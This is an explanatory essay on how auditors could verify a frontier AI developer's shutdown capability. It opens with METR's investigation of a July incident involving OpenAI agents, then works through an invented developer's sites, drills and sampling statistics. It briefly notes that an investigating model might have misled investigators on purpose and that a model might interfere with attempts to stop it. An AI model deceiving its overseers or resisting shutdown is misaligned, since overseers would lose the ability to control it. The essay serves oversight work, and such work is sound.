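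The investigators got unusually deep access in a short time, but OpenAI had defined the subject. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about how the agents behaved from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs and the shutdown itself, which began six days after the period ended. The dates on which OpenAI stopped its research model therefore rest on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, but they were helping its lawyers.

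The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, but they could ask for more data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided a much broader one.

They then tested whether the new set was complete by taking 100 random messages that agents had sent and looking for the record of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The method works because the messages and the agents' records were separate sources, so comparing them could reveal gaps in either. An examiner who has only a developer's list of where its model runs has nothing to compare it with.

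The three investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found mistakes in the agents' work and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators on purpose. Having to examine a developer with its own product is a problem accountants don't have, though with more time the investigators could have checked more by hand.

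OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It acknowledged that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its findings. METR's colleague Rif Saurous described this "soft pressure" to California senators in October.

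METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder. Anthropic planned to have METR review Anthropic's incidents. Both reviews depended on an invitation from the company, which could set the terms. The Illinois audit will not need an invitation, but it happens once a year, so an auditor may not examine an attack like July's until months after the developer has rebuilt the systems involved.

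## What an auditor could check, worked through for one developer

Suppose an auditor had the right to examine a developer's ability to shut down its models, and several months to do it. What they could establish is easiest to see in a worked example. Larkfield is an invented developer, and all the figures about it here are invented too. It has:

- two training clusters, one of its own and one that it rents from a cloud company;
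- 200 serving sites, which are groups of servers that answer customers' requests. Larkfield's staff run 160 of them, the staff of two cloud partners run 37, and three are in customers' own data centres;
- internal agents that write code and run experiments, using a newer model that Larkfield has not released;
- about 900 customer fine-tunes, which run at the same 200 sites.

Larkfield claims that it can promptly stop every copy of its models that it controls.

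The auditor would need to work at the second of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose. An auditor at the lowest level can't detect gaps between a company's documents and its actual practice, so they could miss a well-documented shutdown procedure that fails in use. At the second level, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that such an audit might cost $1 million or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level.

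### Deciding what "promptly" means

The auditor can't test Larkfield's claim as worded until someone sets a time limit, defines the events that start and stop the clock, and specifies which copies of the model count. A statute or regulator could do this. If neither has, Larkfield has to define these terms in its safety framework, and the auditor can decline to give an opinion until it does.

Suppose Larkfield commits to shutting down the copies its own staff run within 60 minutes, those at partners' sites within four hours and those in customers' data centres within 24 hours. The clock starts when someone with authority gives the order and stops when the last process running the model ends, so slowing a model down does not count. Copies include fine-tunes, checkpoints and the unreleased model.

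The limit has to apply to the slowest site in each group. If 199 sites stop in 20 minutes and one takes nine hours, the average is under 23 minutes, and a report that gave only the average would hide the nine-hour delay.

Timing a shutdown from the order leaves out the time staff take to notice a problem and decide what to do, which was the more harmful delay in the July attack on Hugging Face. The auditor can time the decision separately and report both figures.

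The auditor needs only the framework and the partners' contracts for this step, which disrupts nothing. The step sets the pass mark for the later tests but doesn't prove anything about Larkfield's servers.

### Looking for copies that are not on the list

Larkfield gives the auditor a list of 197 serving sites. To find sites missing from the list, the auditor has to start from other records and check that each site in them is listed. Picking sites from the list and confirming that they exist would only expose entries for sites that have closed, which are harmless.

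The best records are those written outside Larkfield, such as the cloud partners' invoices, electricity bills and chip suppliers' delivery notes. The auditor can also ask both cloud partners to confirm in writing which of their servers hold Larkfield's models, much as financial auditors ask a client's bank to confirm its balance. In this example, the invoices lead to three sites that Larkfield had left out, all running a preview version for one partner. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the most visible system and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company.

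The auditor could also check Larkfield's internal records. Suppose Larkfield owns or rents 100,000 chips, and its scheduling software accounts for 97,000 of them. If a running copy of the model needs 64 chips, the other 3,000 could be running up to 46 copies. Most of those chips are probably broken or idle, but the auditor would have to check repair records or visit the machines to be sure.

The system that stores the weights logs every server that loads them. The auditor could pick 100 loads at random from this log and check whether each server is on the list. If all 100 are, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of loads went to servers that aren't on it. METR tested the completeness of OpenAI's records in a similar way in August.

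But that finding covers loads rather than the copies the claim is about. A server that loaded the weights once in March and has run them ever since accounts for only one of many thousands of loads, so a random sample of loads will almost certainly miss it. The last checkpoint that OpenAI found in July was an obscure copy like this, with little traffic. The auditor would do better to have software compare every destination in the log with the list, which takes very little extra effort.

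This step needs the most sensitive access, because records of what the chips are doing also reveal training runs that Larkfield hasn't announced. The auditor might have to read them on Larkfield's premises. The work doesn't interrupt any service. A successful check shows that the list agrees with several sets of records kept for other reasons. Someone who wanted to hide a copy would have to alter all of those records, or use hardware that appears in none of them. Brundage and colleagues accept that an auditor at the second level would miss such a "shadow" system.

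### Reaching the people who can give the order

The auditor next checks who can order a shutdown, whether their credentials work, and whether they answer the phone at hours the auditor picks at random.

Larkfield requires two of three named executives to agree, which guards against a mistake or a malicious insider. Suppose an auditor estimates from the test calls that each of them answers within ten minutes on 80% of nights. If their absences are unrelated, at least two will answer on about 90% of nights, and the order will have to wait on the rest. Adding two more executives to the list would raise the figure to just over 99%. Letting any one of the original three act alone would achieve about the same, but would remove the protection of a second opinion.

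Their absences may well be related, since all three might be on the same flight to a conference. Larkfield can forbid them from flying together, and the auditor can check travel records to see whether they follow the rule.

The auditor also has to call the partners' night numbers, which may reach an engineer who can stop the model or a help desk that opens a ticket for the next working day. The contract should give Larkfield the right to demand a stop and should set a response time, because an engineer who helps during the test may have left by the time there is an emergency.

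These checks cost some people some sleep. They prove that the right people could be reached on the nights the auditor tried.

### How many sites to test

Suppose a software update has broken the stop control at 4 of the 200 sites and nobody has noticed. An auditor who tests 20 sites at random will miss the fault if all four bad sites are among the 180 untested ones. The probability of this is 180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197, or about 65%.

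| Sites tested, out of 200 | Chance of missing all four faulty sites |
|---|---|
| 20 | 65% |
| 50 | 31% |
| 105 | 5% |
| 150 | 0.4% |

So the auditor needs to test 105 sites, more than half of them, for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. If only one site were faulty, the auditor would have to test 190. Finding no faults in a sample of 20 is weak evidence, because at 95% confidence as many as 26 sites could still be faulty.

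An auditor who suspects where the faults are can do better than a random sample. The 40 sites that other companies run are the most likely to have problems, so the auditor could test all of them and use the remaining 65 tests on a random sample of Larkfield's own 160. If the four faults are at partners' or customers' sites, the auditor is then certain to find them. If they are all at Larkfield's own sites, the chance of missing all four rises from 5% to 12%, which seems acceptable.

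Stopping a site means moving its customers elsewhere for a while. If the 200 sites normally run at 80% of capacity, 160 of them can carry all the traffic, so Larkfield can stop up to 40 at a time without turning anyone away. Testing 105 sites would take three rounds, and testing all 200 would take five. A developer that stopped a different 40 every month would test each site at least twice a year. The auditor could attend some rounds and inspect the records of the rest, so sampling is mainly a problem for an auditor who visits once. The three customers' data centres are an exception, since their traffic may have nowhere else to go and their owners would have to agree to the test.

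### Watching a drill from start to finish

Testing a stop control at one site doesn't cover the phone calls, the decision or the handover to partners. To check all of these together, the auditor needs a witnessed drill, which is a rehearsed shutdown that an outsider watches and times. The auditor picks a Sunday at random and, at 2 a.m., hands the engineer on duty a description of an emergency. The order to shut down is real, but it applies to only 40 sites: 32 that Larkfield runs, seven at partners and one in a customer's data centre.

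| Event | Time since the alert | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Two executives agree to stop the model | 18 min | 0 |
| Staff finish blocking new requests at Larkfield's own sites | 22 min | 4 min |
| The last process ends at those sites | 41 min | 23 min |
| The last process ends at the partners' sites | 3 h 30 min | 3 h 12 min |
| The customer's data centre stops its copy | 30 h 30 min | 30 h 12 min |

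Larkfield meets its own limits at the first two kinds of site. Shutdown at its own sites took 41 minutes, but 18 of those passed before anyone touched a server, so a better phone rota would help more than faster software. The customer's data centre missed the 24-hour limit because the only person there who could stop the model did not work weekends.

The drill should also include a training cluster and the internal agents. Larkfield can schedule the training halt for just after a checkpoint, so that it loses little work. Stopping agents is harder, because an agent interrupted during a task may leave a database or software partly changed. Staff need a record of what each agent was doing, and the auditor can ask to see it.

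A successful drill proves that the whole chain worked once, under that night's conditions. Even if Larkfield held a drill every month for a year and none failed, an auditor could rule out only failure rates above 22% at 95% confidence, because a system that failed 22% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing twelve drills in a row (0.78¹²). Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 drills without a failure, which is nearly five years of monthly drills or about 14 months of weekly ones. By then Larkfield would have replaced much of the system that the early drills tested.

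The calculation also relies on drills being representative of real emergencies. Staff who know a drill is due this month keep their phones on. Keeping the date secret helps, though someone at Larkfield has to know it so the company can warn customers.

Stopping 40 sites can't show whether Larkfield could stop all 200 at once, when the control software has to send five times as many commands and both partners get the call on the same night. A full stop would show that, and it would test every listed site, so the auditor would not need to sample. But it would take Larkfield's whole service offline. Suppose each full stop and restart takes 90 minutes, and Larkfield has promised its customers 99.9% availability, which allows 8.76 hours offline per year. Monthly full drills would take 18 hours a year and break that promise, so one full drill a year and partial drills in the other months would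 be a reasonable compromise.

### Confirming that nothing still runs

After the drill, Larkfield's dashboard lists all 40 sites as stopped. The dashboard gets its information from the same software that sent the stop commands. A server that lost contact with that software might disappear from the screen and keep answering requests, so the auditor needs evidence from another source.

The simplest test is to send requests from outside to each stopped site and to every fine-tune that ran there. A program can try all 900 fine-tunes in minutes, so the auditor doesn't need to sample. For internal copies that don't accept outside requests, the auditor can check the processes running on the machines and the network traffic. Electricity readings help if a site runs nothing else, but if it also hosts other models, one more copy might not show up in them.

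A copy could also be running under another name. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures, patterns in a model's outputs that identify it, to confirm that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. The same signatures could show that a Larkfield product with a different name still runs the model Larkfield says it has stopped. Fine-tuning may change these patterns, so finding a match would be stronger evidence than finding none.

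The auditor should check again an hour later and the next day, because server software commonly restarts any process that ends unexpectedly. If the shutdown leaves this feature on, the model can be running again within minutes.

Signed records from special hardware may eventually help an auditor confirm which model a machine is running. In August, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that produces a signed record of the code it runs. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google could not see the test questions and the evaluators could not see the weights. But the trial fitted on a single chip, and Google's own services signed and verified the record, so the evaluators still had to trust Google. Even without these limits, the records would cover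 only the machines that Larkfield had enrolled, and the auditor would still have to find any others.

This step needs access to machines and network records at the stopped sites, including partners' sites, and it disrupts little. It proves that the listed copies stopped and stayed stopped for as long as the auditor kept checking.

### Restoring the model and warning critical users

Staff who doubt that they can bring a model back will hesitate to stop it, so the auditor should watch the restart as well. The auditor can easily check that the right weights were restored by comparing a digital fingerprint of the file with one from before the drill. Checking the rest of the system takes longer. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model's real behaviour depends on its filters, tool access, request limits and monitoring, and that small changes to these can matter a great deal. If Larkfield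 restarts its model with last year's filters, the restored service may be more dangerous than the one it stopped.

Larkfield also keeps a list of 60 customers, such as hospitals and utilities, where a sudden outage could put people in danger. A test message is easy to send, so it can go to all 60. If 51 of them (85%) acknowledge it within 15 minutes, the auditor can give Larkfield the names of the other nine. The message must be clearly marked as a test, or a hospital may start moving patients' records to a backup system for no reason.

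This proves that Larkfield can warn the critical customers it knows about. It won't know about many other critical users, because they bought the model through a cloud partner or inside another company's software. In the ITPro article on kill switches, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advised organisations to identify which of their critical processes depend on AI models, and from which providers. Larkfield could ask its business customers for this information, but it can't make them collect it.

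### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company could keep this evidence current, which an auditor who visits once a year can't do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same.

Anthropic has gone further so far. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work on these terms. Its six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes, but it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can then describe what it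 removed and say whether it thought the request was justified.

Terms like these would suit Larkfield's auditor well. The auditor could use the staff's own search tools to look for copies of the model in records that nobody had thought to hand over. The auditor could also publish that a customer's data centre took 30 hours to stop its copy, without naming the customer. METR's job covers Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, which is broad enough to include a shutdown test if METR chose to run one.

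In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for narrower tasks, none of which is to check whether its staff can stop a model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and is planning another test of its monitoring. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception.

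The terms would also make that job hard. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, and that OpenAI decides which employees it can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. A shutdown auditor could time a drill under those rules but couldn't search for a forgotten copy, because it wouldn't be among the agreed models.

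Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This is less of a handicap for a shutdown audit than it sounds, because the auditor can test some claims directly. If an engineer told Larkfield's auditor in confidence that one partner never answers at night, the auditor could ring the partner at 3 a.m.

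In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot and thought OpenAI had picked credible partners, but argued that the pilot did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He is right by the standard of that promise, though OpenAI presents the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House accord, whose terms are less demanding than Altman's promise.

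Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that even Anthropic's arrangement is enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and calls the areas such auditors never reach "sampling error dressed up as assurance". His objection is strong for a team that has to judge everything a company does, but weaker for one that only checks shutdown. If each of six people can witness two site tests a day, they can get through 105 sites in nine working days. Krell's warning applies better to the search for unlisted copies, which would take them much longer.

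Who pays the evaluator also varies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies already had a joint business group. California's proposal to assign auditors is meant to reduce this kind of conflict of interest.

### What the auditor could not settle

If Larkfield has published the weights of an older model, the auditor can only record that the claim excludes them. Theft is harder to rule out. Copying a one-terabyte weights file over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours and would leave a long trace in the network logs, but a careful thief might send the file in small pieces over several months. The auditor could report that the logs contain no sign of theft, which is much weaker than reporting that no stolen copy exists.

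Each new set of records also makes an unlisted copy of the model less likely, but a copy could still be running on hardware that appears in none of them. At the third level of assurance, auditors would have continuous access to accounts of all the company's computing. The fourth would add unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers who report hidden hardware. Brundage and colleagues guessed in January 2026 that the third level might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

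A drill also reveals little about whether Larkfield would use its shutdown capability in a real emergency. Agreeing to stop is easy at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, with 40 sites and no lost customers. In an emergency, the evidence would probably be ambiguous, and if Larkfield earns $2 billion a year, a full stop would cost it about $228,000 an hour in revenue. The auditor can check whether the framework names conditions for a shutdown and what staff did about past alerts. If staff have repeatedly explained away alerts that met the conditions, the auditor should report it. But a clean history can't guarantee that Larkfield would shut down when it should, particularly when the stakes are higher than ever.

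Stop controls can also break between audits. If each site had a 1 in 500 chance each week of a software change that broke its stop control without anyone noticing, about 20 of the 200 sites would be faulty after a year with no tests. The auditor can deal with some of this by listing the events that end the opinion's validity, such as a new partner, a new version of the stop software or a change in who can give the order. Larkfield would have to tell the auditor about these events, unless an evaluator on site saw them first.

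Finally, a model might interfere with attempts to stop it. To judge how likely that is, the auditor would need tests of the model's behaviour as well as tests of Larkfield's servers and staff.

### What the auditor could sign

The table assumes the auditor tested all 40 sites that other companies run and 65 of Larkfield's own. It also assumes the slow data centre was the only fault found, and that Larkfield completed twelve monthly drills in which everything else worked.

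| Claim | Would the auditor sign it? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| In the witnessed drill, Larkfield stopped 32 of its own sites within 23 minutes of the order | Yes | The auditor watched, timed and checked it |
| The list of sites matches the partners' invoices, the chip records and the storage logs | Yes, after Larkfield adds the three missing sites | Covers only the records the auditor compared |
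| All 200 listed sites have a working stop control | With conditions | The auditor did not test 95 of them, and four faults there would have had a 12% chance of escaping notice |
| Larkfield can stop partners' copies within four hours | With conditions | True when tested; lapses if a partner, a contract or the stop software changes |
| Larkfield can get a shutdown order at any hour | With conditions | Two executives answer within ten minutes on about 90% of nights |
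| Larkfield can warn its critical customers | With conditions | 51 of 60 acknowledged within 15 minutes; leaves out indirect users |
| Larkfield can stop every customer's copy within 24 hours | No | One took more than 30 hours |
| The shutdown will work in an emergency | No | Twelve clean drills still allow a failure rate of up to 22% |
| Larkfield has no copies outside the list | No | The records can't cover hardware that appears in none of them |
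| Nobody else holds a copy | No | Stolen copies may leave no trace |
| Larkfield will stop a dangerous model | No | This depends on a decision that nobody has made yet |
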